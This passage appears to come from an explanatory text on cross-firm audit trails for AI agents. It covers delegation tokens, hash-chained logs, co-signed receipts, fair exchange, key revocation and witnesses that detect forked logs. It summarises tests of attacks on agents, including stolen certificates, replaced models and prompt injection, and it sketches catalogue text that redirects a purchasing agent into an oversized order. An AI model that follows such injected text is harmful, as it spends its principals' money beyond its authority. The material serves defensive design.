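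For firms that trade occasionally and do not trust each other, separate logs with cross-links look the most practical. The firms have to agree only on the format of hashes and receipts, and each keeps its other business out of the exchange. The drawback is that the verifier has to obtain and compare three logs. Firms can also combine layouts, for example by passing along a small token that proves authority while each keeps its own log of what it did.

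### What an agent was allowed to do

Suppose Buyer has agreed to pay for the freight. Three people or agents grant permissions in turn:

- Buyer's purchasing manager lets Buyer's agent order up to 500 units and spend up to €900 on freight until 18 September.
- Buyer's agent lets Supplier's agent book freight for up to 400 units, at a cost of up to €600, until 16 September.
- Supplier's agent lets Carrier's agent charge Buyer up to €450 for this shipment.

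Each grant is narrower than the one before, which engineers call attenuation. In *AgentCap* (2026), a request to widen the permissions is malformed, so no policy can approve it. The verifier works from the last token back to the first, checking each token's signature and limits and whether anyone has revoked it. It never reuses an earlier result, because someone may have revoked a permission since then.

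Ordinary tokens are poorly suited to delegation. A common format is the JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed statement that identifies a user and lists permissions. Nobody can edit a JWT after signing, so an agent that delegates part of a task has to hand over the whole token. In an example from *CAPMAS* (2026), agents that need access only to project data also receive permissions for personnel data. OAuth Token Exchange, an existing standard, lets an agent trade a broad token for a narrower one, but the agent has to contact a central server at every handoff.

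*Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that the standard can list the successive parties in nested "act" claims, but objects that listing them does not make each party's permissions narrower than the last. Because the standard can list the parties, Prakash (2026) goes too far in arguing, in *AIP*, that this exchange also loses the record of the original authorisation.

Anyone who holds a macaroon, another type of token, can add a restriction to it, such as a time limit, without contacting the issuer. But macaroons rely on HMACs, so any firm that can check one can also forge one. Prakash therefore builds AIP on Biscuit, a format with public-key signatures. An AIP token starts with a block that sets the overall limits. Each agent that delegates adds a block with narrower permissions and a stated purpose, and the last agent may add a block with the cost and a hash of the result. Each delegation adds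 340 to 380 bytes, and checking five delegations takes less than a millisecond. Prakash reports that AIP rejected all 600 attacks in a test, but the test covered only six categories, which Prakash had selected.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that recent proposals agree on the main points, which are to preserve the chain, narrow the permissions at each hop, tie them to one task and produce evidence for an audit. It calls this agreement an intuition that a few early sources share, not a settled consensus.

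### What an agent did

A valid delegation token does not show what the agent did. Carrier's token would be valid whether Carrier moved 400 units, 4,000 or none. Actions that are each permitted can also be unsafe in combination. *Bounded Agents* points out that an agent may be allowed to read documents and to send email, but not to email confidential documents to outsiders. AIP's final block does describe the outcome, but only as reported by the agent that did the work.

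Conversely, a log of actions may not show who authorised them. Suppose Supplier's agent handles two orders from Buyer on the same day, each with its own token, and books two trucks. If the log lists only the bookings, nobody can tell which token covered which truck. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that if no logged event contains its delegation, different assignments of actions to delegations can fit the same log. The paper's worked example fails to show this, because the two assignments it compares are identical. The proof still holds, but the result follows almost directly from the assumption. In practice, software therefore has to record the authority for an action when the action takes place.

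A case identifier alone is not enough to link records across firms. Mishra and Sharad note that retries can split one delegation over several sessions, that agents on other systems start their own sessions, and that a flat identifier cannot show that one delegation came from another. They therefore distinguish an authority graph, which shows who delegated to whom, from an execution graph, which shows which action led to which. *Mandato* (2026) connects the two by storing in each hash-chained record a reference to the exact chain of mandates (signed permissions) that the software applied. In the example, the token hash in Supplier's record 88 makes the same connection.

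### From a person's instruction to later actions

The order has a history inside Buyer, where an employee told the agent what to buy. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a way to link such an instruction to the actions that follow in other firms. Their proposal is another Internet-Draft, from May 2026, and its field names are placeholders. It has four types of record:

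- An interaction record captures what passes between a person and an agent, such as "order 400 units of K7".
- An action record describes a call to a tool or service at the point where it takes effect.
- A delegation record states who gave which permissions to whom.
- An authorisation transition record captures a change in permissions, such as a manager raising the freight limit.

All records from one piece of work share a "trace_id", and each has a "parent_id" that identifies the event before it. The verifier can start with the truck booking and follow these identifiers back to the employee's instruction. The authorisation records, read in order, show which permissions were in force at each step. The draft keeps the signed chain of delegations, which is the evidence of authority, in the access token. The audit data holds a separate list of the parties for tracing activity.

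Under this design, Supplier's service records the request as it received it, not as Buyer's agent described it. If the employee typed 400 and Supplier received 4,000, the two records point to an error on Buyer's side. However, the "parent_id" in the draft's examples is a plain name, such as "int-001", not a hash, so Buyer could change the instruction in the parent record without breaking the link. Kuehlewind and Birkholz rely on signatures and registration in an outside log to prevent this. A hash of the parent record would also expose the change, if Supplier had stored that hash at the time.

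The examples also give each record a single parent. That is enough to describe a split into parallel tasks, but the record of the shipment's release in the earlier example would need two parents. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture does not help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude.

### Receipts that the next action requires

Receipts can help decide whether an action goes ahead, as well as support a later investigation. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes that software require signed evidence before an agent takes a high-risk action. The agent declares the action to a "hub", which returns a random identifier and a list of the evidence needed. The agent then collects signed statements from independent sources. Each statement contains the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot reuse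 it for another action. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, confirms that the evidence is complete and applies a fixed policy. If the policy permits the action, the hub either carries it out or gives the agent a narrowly scoped token for it.

A successful action produces a signed execution receipt, which the policy for a later action can require. In one of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, an agent tries to prescribe a drug to a patient who has moved from another provider. The hub blocks the prescription until it has a receipt showing that the patient's medical records have been released.

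Carrier could apply a similar rule before the truck leaves, such as requiring Buyer's signed confirmation of 400 units and a signed weight from Supplier's warehouse. A load of 4,000 would weigh about ten times as much as expected, so Carrier would stop the shipment before a dispute arose. The rule would also give Supplier a reason to produce receipts, since Carrier would not ship its goods without them.

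The evidence may still be wrong, because the hub can confirm that the warehouse signed a weight but not that the scale was accurate. The load could also change after weighing, a risk Salfeld-Nebgen limits with short expiry times. The checks take time, which may not be worthwhile for routine orders. Firms would also have to decide whose hub to trust, much like deciding who runs a shared log. Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof of concept, but the paper contains no measurements of how well it works.

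### A test with eight simulated organisations

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, built and tested a system for agents that work across organisations. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority and exchanges public keys with its partners, so they need no common authority above them. ATI checks:

- the requesting agent's key;
- its certificate;
- whether an agent's model, tools and instructions match an approved configuration;
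- whether the rules permit each tool call.

It then writes the permitted tool calls to a signed, hash-linked log.

The simulation contained eight organisations, modelled on university administrations, with five agents each, and used six software frameworks in total. Nguyen and Husain devised 14 attacks, such as a stolen certificate, a replaced model and an instruction to change another organisation's records. They planned 75 trials of each attack, with five wordings tested three times on each of five language models. A panel of five models judged whether the system had stopped the attack, which the study calls containment.

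| Checks in use | Containment across the 14 attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Identity | 49% |
| Identity and certificates | 61% |
| Identity, certificates and configuration | 76% |
| All four, including rules for tool calls | 84% |

For three attacks, Nguyen and Husain ran only the baseline and the deciding check, and inferred the other values. On the 11 attacks they ran in full, containment rose from 40% to 80%. Normal tasks succeeded 92% of the time with ATI and 91% without it. The checks for a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds on a laptop, which is negligible compared with a language model's response time.

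Containment varied widely around the average, depending on the attack. The configuration check raised containment of replaced models from 0% to 100%. The rules for tool calls raised containment of unauthorised requests to change another organisation's records from 16% to 71%. Containment of prompt injection, in which hostile text in the data redirects an agent, stayed at about 52% because none of the checks addresses it. The 43% baseline depends heavily on the models, since without ATI an attack fails only if the model refuses it or makes a mistake. The study used models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which were far behind the leading models by 2026. Four of the five judges were also models under test, although the judges usually agreed.

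These containment figures don't measure the audit log, which blocks nothing. Nguyen and Husain tested the log separately and briefly. When they changed an entry's agent, model, timestamp, tool or argument hash, or forged its signature, verification failed at that entry. When they deleted entries from the end, the log still passed verification, as other chains do when checked on their own.

The study also provides little evidence about logs that different firms control. All eight organisations ran in one process and wrote to one shared log, and the attack trials involved only two of them. ATI checked the requester's key and certificate when a request first entered the simulation. When the request passed to a second organisation, ATI's only entry check was whether anyone had revoked that partner. Nguyen and Husain left out delegation tokens because one monitor could see every call, and the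 log did not record who had delegated to whom. They expect a real deployment to send a signature and certificate with every hop and to keep one log per organisation. In that arrangement, a partner that had stored a recent head could also have detected the entries missing from the end.

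## Who signs each record, and whether a signature can be disowned

A signed receipt is good evidence against the firm that signed it but much weaker evidence in that firm's favour. If Buyer says it ordered 400 units and Supplier says the order was for 4,000, Buyer can hold Supplier to a receipt for 400 that Supplier signed. A receipt for 4,000 signed only by Supplier just repeats Supplier's claim. The value of a record depends on who signed it and what that party could see.

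### Four possible signers

Most tools for monitoring agents collect their data inside the agent's own process or its operator's systems. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) argues that a compromised agent, or an operator with something to hide, can then falsify the record of its own conduct. Buyer's order has four possible signers.

| Signer | What it can observe | What it can forge or hide |
|---|---|---|
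| Buyer's agent, or the software that runs it | The employee's instruction, the model's output and the call to Supplier | All of it, because it writes the record and holds the key |
| A proxy that Buyer runs between its agent and other firms | Every call that passes through it, but none that goes around it | Buyer can forge the proxy's records; the agent cannot, if the key is out of its reach |
| Supplier, as the counterparty | The order as it arrived, and Supplier's own response | Its own receipts, but not Buyer's signature |
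| An independent recorder | Whatever the firms send to it or route through it | Its own records, though it has less to gain from doing so |

*Auditable Agents* (2026) describes Aegis, a proxy firewall that inspects each tool call before it runs and produces signed, hash-chained records. It worked with 14 agent frameworks, blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Such a proxy helps Buyer's security team when hostile text has redirected the agent, but it is of little use to Supplier because Buyer controls it.

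Figuera compared seven other receipt systems, and in six of them the signer is on the operator's side. The agent or its platform signs in two of the six, and a proxy, gateway or similar component signs in the other four. One of those four, Pipelock, lists signing by an independent third party as a future feature. In the seventh system, Signet, the server that receives the call signs its response with its own key. Figuera's comparison table marks Signet as lacking receiver signatures, which contradicts the paper's text.

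Li's AEGIS (Agent Execution Governance and Integrity Protocol), which is unrelated to the firewall with almost the same name, specifies how an independent third party would record agents' actions across platforms in a hash chain that others can verify. Li reviewed 25 systems and concluded that none met all six of the core requirements. However, a check on 42 of the ratings found only modest agreement between raters (a weighted kappa of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement), although 92.9% of those ratings were close to each other. Li's open-source implementation comes with 202 tests, covering areas such as conformance to the protocol and the detection of tampering. The tests do not establish whether a commercial recorder would see every action or remain independent of its customers.

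If Buyer and Supplier each send copies of their records to a recorder, it can later show what each firm claimed and when, but not which figure was on the order. If the order itself passes through the recorder, it can confirm the figure, but this also exposes information about both firms' business to it, and an outage at the recorder could stop them from trading. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) requires a claim of complete logging to rest on an independent record that every relevant action must reach. Even such a record does not rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path.

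Independence is also a matter of degree. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades an auditor on whom it works for, what technology it shares with the system under audit, and where its evidence comes from. By that standard, a separate company that runs its recorder on Buyer's servers and reads Buyer's logs has little independence from Buyer.

### Signatures from both firms

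Since each firm's signature counts mainly against that firm, a record with both signatures is stronger than either alone. Buyer signs the order, and Supplier then signs a statement that includes the order's hash, Buyer's signature and Supplier's answer:

- b = Sign(Buyer's private key, order)
- s = Sign(Supplier's private key, H(order) || b || "accepted")

The order and the two signatures form a co-signed receipt. Neither firm can change the order alone, because the other's signature covers it too. A verifier can confirm what the firms agreed to using only the receipt and the two public keys, without opening either firm's log. Signet introduced co-signing by the agent's side and the server in version 0.4.

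Co-signing a record does not protect parties who did not sign it. Buyer and Supplier could later sign a second version together and use it against Carrier, unless Carrier already held a hash of the first.

### How Sello works

Figuera's own protocol, Sello, relies on the counterparty to sign. It distinguishes an agent's owner from its operator. Suppose that Buyer owns its purchasing agent but a hosting company runs it. Buyer wants to know what the agent did without having to trust the agent or the hosting company. An order would go through these steps:

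1. Buyer generates a pair of encryption keys. The issuer of the agent's authorisation token puts the public key into the token, along with a list of acceptable public logs, and signs it.
2. The agent sends Supplier the order and the token.
3. Supplier checks the issuer's signature on the token, then carries out the request or refuses it.
4. Supplier writes a receipt that contains an identifier for the agent, the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
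5. Supplier encrypts the receipt with Buyer's public key and signs the encrypted version with its own private key. A readable header contains an identifier for Supplier's key, the hash of the token and the address of the log.
6. Supplier submits the package to the log, which returns an inclusion proof.
7. Buyer later hashes its copy of the token and searches the logs for that value. It checks the log's address, the inclusion proof and Supplier's signature, then decrypts the receipt.

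The public key has to be in the signed token because Supplier may not know who owns the agent. If the agent could tell Supplier which key to use, a compromised agent could name its own key, and Buyer would not be able to read the receipts. Figuera believes this use of a token is new.

The receipt contains only a hash of the order. If Buyer's copy shows 400 and its hash differs from the one in the receipt, Buyer knows that Supplier acted on a different order, but not what was in it.

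The protocol needs little computing power. On an Apple M2 laptop, Figuera measured a median of about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one. The signed package is 467 bytes whatever the size of the order, and checking 100,000 receipts would take about 32 seconds of processor time. Figuera ran these tests with a simulated log inside the same program, so they exclude the time a real public log takes to accept an entry. Supplier can answer the agent immediately and submit the receipt in the background, but in the meantime Supplier has already acted and Buyer has no receipt.

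Figuera's threat model treats the agent and its operator as possible attackers, and assumes that at least one of the services the agent calls is honest. This suits an owner who worries about a hosting company, but it suits Buyer's dispute less well because Supplier, the service that signs, has money at stake. Supplier could sign a receipt with the hash of an order for 4,000 units. Buyer would notice that the receipt didn't match its order if it checked promptly, but unless it had signed the original order, its only evidence against the receipt later would be its own copy.

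A service that colludes with the operator can also produce false receipts for calls that never happened. Figuera proposes comparing receipts from several services. A real shipment should produce receipts from both Supplier and Carrier, so a receipt from Supplier alone would look suspicious. Figuera describes this as an additional safeguard without a cryptographic guarantee, and it fails if Carrier also colludes.

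Supplier could also issue a second receipt for an old order, making one order look like two. Sello merges receipts that have the same key, token, action, hashes and time to the nearest second. This catches an exact repeat, but Supplier writes the time and could choose a different second. Sello would also merge two genuine, identical orders from the same second.

The most serious obstacle is that Supplier has no reason to issue receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and suggests three things that might change this: regulation, payment systems that pay only services that issue receipts, and customers who pay more for services that do. Payment looks the most promising for Buyer, which could make a receipt a condition of paying the invoice. Supplier would then have a reason to sign before it gets paid, though not necessarily before the truck leaves. Even with receipts, the owner may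 not see every action, because an action that involves no outside service produces no receipt and a log can fail to return every match.

### Whoever signs last can withhold the signature

Suppose Buyer and Supplier have agreed to co-sign every order. Buyer's agent sends its signed order and waits. Supplier now has a document it can use against Buyer, while Buyer has nothing from Supplier. Supplier could wait to see whether prices rise, then either sign the order or claim it never arrived. If Supplier signs first, Buyer gets the same advantage.

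Computer scientists call this the problem of fair exchange. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, set three requirements for a solution:

- Effectiveness: if both parties follow the protocol and want to complete the exchange, each gets the item it expects.
- Termination: a party that follows the protocol eventually reaches a definite end, either success or cancellation.
- Fairness: if one party cheats, an honest party neither wins nor loses anything valuable.

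In 1980, Even and Yacobi proved that no protocol can meet these requirements if the two parties distrust each other and have no outside help. In outline, the proof that Pagnia and colleagues give assumes that such a protocol exists and derives a contradiction. Applied to the order, it runs as follows:

1. The protocol must end, so in some round, *n*, Buyer first has enough information to reconstruct Supplier's signature.
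2. Supplier distrusts Buyer, so it takes part in round *n* only if it obtained Buyer's signature in an earlier round.
3. After that earlier round, Supplier had Buyer's signature and Buyer did not have Supplier's. Supplier could have stopped there, so the protocol was not fair.

Adding more messages only moves the point at which one firm is ahead.

Even, Goldreich and Lempel (1985), in *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts*, explain that the result covers protocols in which a single message completes the signature and the recipient could not compute even one bit of it before. Ordinary digital signatures sent over a network fit that description. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) credits Pagnia and Gärtner with showing in 1999 that two parties cannot exchange items fairly without a third. Better clocks and faster networks would not remove the need for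 a third party. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved a similar result for a synchronous model, in which processes can rely on time limits for messages. They found no solution without an identified process that everyone trusts in advance.

A protocol can get around the proof by avoiding a single decisive message. In Even and colleagues' randomised protocol, the parties release the secrets behind their signatures one bit at a time, with safeguards that make cheating very likely to be detected. If Supplier stops near the end, it is at most about one bit ahead, so Buyer needs roughly twice as much computing time as Supplier to work out the rest. The exchange is only approximately fair, and it assumes that the two sides have similar computing power, which Supplier could change by renting more machines for an hour.

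### A third party that acts only in a dispute

The simplest solution using a third party is for both firms to send it their signatures. The third party checks that each signature is the one the other firm expects, then forwards both. The third party must then be online for every order, and it sees all the traffic. Optimistic protocols avoid this by involving the third party only when something goes wrong.

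Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, make this possible with verifiable encryption. Supplier can lock its signature so that only the third party can open it, and attach a proof that the locked content really is the promised signature. Buyer can check the proof but cannot extract the signature. A simplified exchange between the two firms could run like this:

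1. Buyer sends the order and a locked version of its signature.
2. Supplier checks the proof and sends a locked version of its signature on the receipt.
3. Buyer checks that proof and sends its actual signature.
4. Supplier sends its actual signature.

Normally the firms finish at step 4 and the third party never hears of the order. If Supplier keeps Buyer's signature and skips step 4, Buyer takes Supplier's locked signature and its own signature on the order to the third party. The third party unlocks Supplier's signature for Buyer and keeps Buyer's signature available for Supplier. If Buyer stops after step 2, Supplier can do the same with Buyer's locked signature from step 1.

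Buyer may also hear nothing after step 1. It can then ask the third party to cancel the exchange, and the third party will then refuse to unlock either signature. If Supplier has already asked to complete the exchange, the third party gives Buyer the receipt instead. Earlier optimistic protocols relied on time limits. As Asokan and colleagues point out, a long limit leaves one party waiting, while a short one exposes the other to cheating. Their protocol lets either party force the exchange to end at any time, as long as the third party is available. A typical exchange takes a few rounds of messages and a few kilobytes, and the firms can keep using common types of signature.

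*A fair protocol for signing contracts* takes a related approach, in which the outsider is a judge who keeps no record of earlier verdicts. The protocol is fair only with high probability, but remains so even if one party has much more computing power than the other. In any of these designs, a dishonest arbiter could still side with Supplier. In *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters*, Küpçü and Lysyanskaya stress that an arbiter who acts only after a fault must still be trustworthy, and consider using several arbiters to reduce the trust placed in any one of them.

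Fair exchange also cannot force Supplier to start the exchange. In the simplified protocol, Supplier reads the order at step 1 and could ship the goods without signing anything. The problem is worse for Buyer's correction, "400, please, not 4,000", which Supplier may prefer never to have received. For such cases, Even and colleagues describe certified electronic mail, which gives the recipient the message if and only if the sender gets a receipt for its contents. (Ordinary certified post proves only that something arrived.) Supplier could still decline the message, but it would have to do so before reading it, so it could not refuse only the corrections it dislikes.

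For routine orders, a simpler arrangement may be enough. Even and colleagues mention a "cancellation center", a reliable third party that only accepts cancellations. Buyer sends its signed order and waits for Supplier's signature. If none comes within a reasonable time, Buyer cancels at the centre, and the signed order no longer binds it. However, a firm can also cancel for other reasons until the period ends, so Supplier should not load the truck before then. Without any third party, the firms have to argue disputes outside the system with whatever evidence they kept. Pagnia and colleagues rank this as a weaker form of fairness, since lawsuits are expensive and in most countries it was unclear what proof a court would accept.

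### How firms recognise each other's keys

All these signatures depend on each firm knowing which public keys belong to the others. The three firms in the example can form a federation of certificate authorities, as in Agent Trust Infrastructure, where each organisation certifies its own agents. Buyer and Supplier could email each other their authorities' public keys when they sign their supply contract, then confirm the keys by telephone in case somebody has tampered with the emails.

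When Supplier's receipt arrives, Buyer's software checks the signature with the public key in the sales agent's certificate. It then uses its stored copy of the key of Supplier's authority to confirm that the authority signed that certificate. It also checks that the certificate is within its validity dates, that Supplier has not revoked it, and that the name on it belongs to Supplier.

The last check is easy to leave out. Suppose Carrier keeps the public keys of all its partners' authorities in one list and accepts any certificate that one of them has signed. Any firm on the list could then impersonate any other. For example, Supplier's authority could issue a certificate for "purchasing agent, Buyer". Supplier could use the matching private key to sign an order for 4,000 units, and Carrier's software would accept the order as Buyer's.

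Carrier must therefore accept Supplier's authority only for Supplier's names, such as those ending in "supplier.example". X.509, the usual format for certificates, has an extension called name constraints for this purpose. Carrier should also store the limit in its own settings, where Supplier cannot change it. Supplier could still invent a new sales agent of its own, but it would then be answerable for whatever that agent signed.

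Exchanging keys directly works for three firms, which need three exchanges, but 40 firms would need 780 if each dealt with all the others. Sello instead uses a central registry, which Figuera regards as a stopgap. The registry is a file that lists services and their public keys, signed by one trusted organisation. This saves work, but that organisation could replace Supplier's key with its own and sign receipts in Supplier's name.

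Firms also need a way to announce that a key is no longer valid. An authority can publish a signed list of revoked certificates, which its partners download at intervals, or answer queries about individual certificates. It can also issue certificates that expire after a few hours, so a stolen key soon becomes useless. Each method leaves a delay before partners stop accepting the key. Sello's owners may rely on a saved copy of the registry for up to 24 hours. Under the same rule, if Carrier downloaded its copy at 8:00 and Supplier revoked a stolen key at 9:00, Carrier could accept the thief's signatures until 8:00 the next morning.

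Verifiers still need a revoked or replaced key in a dispute about earlier events. Supplier may replace its keys every few months, so a verifier who examines the order two years later needs the old public key, its certificate and the date of any revocation. Sello gives each new key a new identifier and keeps the old keys for checking old receipts.

### "Our key was stolen"

Suppose Supplier presents an order for 4,000 units with a valid signature from Buyer's agent. Buyer replies that someone stole the agent's key and signed the order. Verifying the signature cannot disprove this, because a signature made by a thief with the stolen key passes the same check as one made by the owner.

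The date inside the order does not prove when it was signed, because the signature covers whatever date the signer wrote. A thief who takes the key on 16 September can sign an order dated 14 September, and so can an employee at Buyer with access to the key. The verifier needs a time that the signer did not choose, such as when an outside log accepted the signed order.

Suppose Supplier submitted the order to such a log, which recorded it at 9:31 on 14 September. If Buyer's evidence of theft is a break-in on 15 September, the defence fails because the signature already existed. If the break-in was on 13 September, the log entry doesn't rule out the defence, and the verifier needs other evidence.

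Buyer's audit chain may help show whether a thief signed the order. In the exchange described earlier, Buyer's agent sent the head B41 along with its order. A thief who had only the signing key would not know that value. If Buyer's log contains a matching record 41, somebody had access to the log as well as the key, which makes an outside thief less likely. Buyer could rewrite its log to remove the match, but the rewritten log might conflict with heads it had sent to other partners. Where Buyer kept the key also matters. Some hardware modules sign without ever releasing the private key, so a thief would have had to use the module itself, and its access records may show when.

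Figuera's rule for revoked keys in Sello uses the log's time. If a key is on the revocation list, the owner rejects every receipt signed with it that the log accepted at or after the time of revocation. For example, if the list gives noon on 15 September as the revocation time for Supplier's key, the owner rejects every receipt signed with that key that the log accepted at noon that day or later.

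| Receipt | Date the signer wrote | Time in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine and logged promptly | 14 September, 9:30 | 14 September, 9:31 | Accepted |
| Forged and backdated | 14 September, 9:30 | 16 September, 10:00 | Rejected |
| Forged before Supplier noticed the theft | 15 September, 10:00 | 15 September, 10:01 | Accepted, although false |
| Genuine but logged late | 15 September, 11:50 | 15 September, 12:05 | Rejected, although true |

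The rule rejects the backdated receipt, which would have been accepted based on the signer's own date. It cannot detect a forgery made between the theft and the revocation. The case in the last row could arise in Sello because services may submit receipts in the background. Buyer can reduce that risk by treating an order as unconfirmed until it has the inclusion proof.

Figuera presents the rule as new to transparency logs and agent receipts, but the principle is older. Software publishers have long used outside timestamps to keep a program's signature valid after its certificate expires. The log's time is also trustworthy only if the log's operator cannot alter it, which requires outside witnesses.

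The rule leaves open who decides the time of revocation. If Supplier can announce on 16 September that a thief took its key on the 13th, it can disown every receipt since the 13th, including the one for 400 units. The firms can prevent this by entering revocation notices in the same log. A receipt logged before the notice would then count as Supplier's unless Supplier proved an earlier theft. That can be hard on a firm that really was robbed, but the firm that holds a key is best placed to protect it and to notice its loss. Partners can limit the damage by agreeing to cap the order value that one key can approve.

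The log's timestamp also shows only that a signature existed by that time. To show that the signature is not much older, the signer can include a counterparty's latest head in what it signs, as in a cross-link. A receipt that contains B41 and enters the log at 9:31 must have been signed between B41's creation and 9:31.

### A key's signature and a firm's agreement

Engineers describe signatures as providing "non-repudiation", meaning that the signer cannot later deny having signed. The word promises more than the mathematics delivers. A valid signature proves that someone used a particular private key on particular bytes. To get from there to "Buyer agreed to buy 4,000 units", a verifier has to establish several further facts:

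- The key belonged to Buyer's agent. The certificate is evidence of this, provided that Buyer's authority issued it correctly.
- Buyer's agent used the key. A theft would break this step, and so would a key that several programs share.
- The agent had authority to place the order. The evidence for this is the delegation token and its limits.
- The signed text expressed an agreement. A receipt that says "received" proves delivery of a message, whereas one that says "accepted" is evidence of consent.

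The last of these depends partly on design. Supplier's software may sign an automatic acknowledgement within milliseconds, before its agent has checked the price or stock. If the receipt does not state which event it records, Buyer will read it as an acceptance and Supplier as a notice that the message arrived. The firms can define separate receipts for receiving, accepting and completing an order, and sign them with separate keys. In one of the protocols in Pagnia and colleagues, the vendor signs with a key reserved for such exchanges, so that the signature has no meaning outside the exchange.

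A genuine key can also produce a signature that nobody at the firm wanted. Suppose that hostile text in a supplier catalogue redirects Buyer's agent, which then signs an order for 4,000 units. Nobody stole the key, the certificate is valid and the log shows the correct time. But the purchasing manager's token allowed the agent to order at most 500 units, and Supplier received a copy of the token with the order, so its software should have refused. The signed message therefore proves both what Buyer's agent ordered and that Supplier had reason to know the agent had exceeded its authority. If Buyer had wanted 400 units and the hostile text had made the agent order 500, the token would have covered the order, and no signature or timestamp would have shown that Buyer wanted fewer.

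## Outside witnesses and public logs against conflicting histories

An outside log's timestamp can disprove a false claim of key theft, but only if the log has a single history. Whoever runs a log can keep two versions and show a different one to each partner. Hashes and signatures do not reveal this equivocation, because both versions can be valid.

### Two logs that both pass

Suppose Supplier wants Carrier to believe that Buyer ordered 4,000 units. The earlier toy chain, which has records for the unit price, quantity and loading bay, can illustrate how Supplier could do this.

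| Version | Quantity | Head after price | Head after quantity | Head after bay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to Buyer | 400 | 50 | 953 | 642 |
| Shown to Carrier | 4,000 | 50 | 565 | 578 |

Buyer and Carrier each recompute the heads and find no break. Each also compares the final head with one it received earlier and finds a match, because Supplier gave each firm the head of the version it showed that firm. Replacing the toy formula with SHA-256 would not help. Nor would adding signatures, because Supplier can sign both versions with its genuine key.

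The two firms can discover the trick only by comparing the heads they hold. A log with three records cannot have both 642 and 578 as its head. If Supplier signed each head together with the number of records, the two signatures prove to anyone that Supplier's log forked. If Buyer's head covers three records and Carrier's covers five, the values will differ even if Supplier is honest. Supplier then has to provide a consistency proof between the two heads, which it cannot do if the versions conflict.

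Buyer and Carrier may never compare heads, since each deals mainly with Supplier. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, in *Practical accountability for distributed systems*, note that the organisations behind a shared system may be business competitors and reluctant to share information. In the earlier exchange, Buyer did receive Carrier's head, C17, which commits to a record containing Supplier's head as Carrier saw it. Buyer therefore holds evidence of the fork, but only as a hash that it cannot interpret until Carrier discloses the record.

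### How PeerReview compares commitments

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) made such comparisons a routine part of exchanging messages. Each computer, or node, keeps a hash chain of everything it sends and receives. With every message it sends an "authenticator", a signed statement that a particular entry in its log has a particular hash. The recipient logs the message and returns its own authenticator with the acknowledgement. Each side then holds a signed commitment to the other's log, much as Buyer held S88 and Supplier held B41.

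PeerReview goes further than cross-links because a node's partners also forward these commitments, called authenticators, to the node's set of witnesses. Periodically, a witness takes the authenticators with the lowest and highest entry numbers and asks the node for every entry in between. The entries must form one chain that contains the hashes in all the other authenticators. If Buyer and Carrier both forward Supplier's signed heads, the witness gets evidence that any other node can check, because Supplier cannot produce a single chain that contains both versions of the order.

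A dishonest partner might withhold an authenticator to protect Supplier. Witnesses therefore search each log they inspect for authenticators from other nodes and send them to those nodes' witnesses.

Haeberlen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, if a node breaks the rules in a way that affects an honest node, all honest nodes will eventually expose, or permanently suspect, at least one of the nodes responsible. Second, honest nodes never expose each other, and any suspicion between them eventually ends. The first guarantee sets no deadline, so the truck may have left long before anyone detects the fork. Other nodes can only suspect, not expose, a node that merely ignores a message, because a slow network has the same effect.

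The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- messages between honest nodes arrive if the sender repeats them often enough;
- nobody can break the hash function or forge a signature;
- each node has one identity, tied to its key;
- for every node, either the node itself or at least one of its witnesses is honest;
- the software is deterministic, and witnesses have a reference copy of it.

Witnesses need the reference copy because they also replay each log to check that the node behaved correctly. Replay does not suit language models, whose outputs vary between runs. The firms could log the model's output as an external input, but replay could not confirm that the output was genuine. Haeberlen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a weather station that reports a gale when there is only a light breeze. The check for forked logs needs no replay, so the three firms could still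 use that part alone.

If PeerReview has to catch every detectable fault, its traffic grows with the square of the number of nodes, which limits it to systems of a few hundred nodes. Accepting a small chance of missing a fault reduces the growth to logarithmic, though neither growth rate matters much for three firms.

### Witnesses that countersign heads

Supplier would not want a PeerReview witness to read its other customers' orders. A witness can detect a fork with much less information if the log uses a Merkle tree:

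1. Supplier adds new records, computes the new tree head and signs it together with the number of records.
2. It sends the signed head to each witness, along with a consistency proof from the last head that the witness signed.
3. The witness compares the new head with the last one it stored for this log. If the proof fails, it refuses to sign. If the number of records is the same but the head differs, it keeps both signed heads as evidence.
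4. If the proof is valid, the witness stores the new head and then countersigns it.
5. Supplier gives Buyer the head, the countersignatures and an inclusion proof for the order.
6. Buyer checks the proof and counts the valid signatures from witnesses on its own list.

The witness sees only hashes and a count. It has to store the head before it signs, because otherwise it could crash, lose the head, and later sign a conflicting one without detecting the conflict. A draft about agents' records on the IETF's tracker also has witnesses publish their countersignatures somewhere that the log's keeper does not control. Outsiders could then look up the heads without relying on Supplier to pass them on.

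A buyer can check countersignatures without contacting the witnesses. Halo-record, the open-source package mentioned earlier, has a simpler design. According to Help Net Security, its witness periodically stores the record count and the hash at the head of the chain. Suppose the witness stored a count of 1,200 on Tuesday night and the operator later deletes 300 of Tuesday's records. The operator can recompute the hashes, but the log will then have only 900 records up to Tuesday night, and the hash at that point won't match the one the witness stored.

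The witness receives the count and head but not the records or a consistency proof, so it cannot confirm that a new head continues the previous one. Someone with access to the log has to check this later. The arrangement detects deletion well, but it detects a fork only if Buyer or Carrier compares its own version of the log with what the witness stored.

### How many signatures are enough

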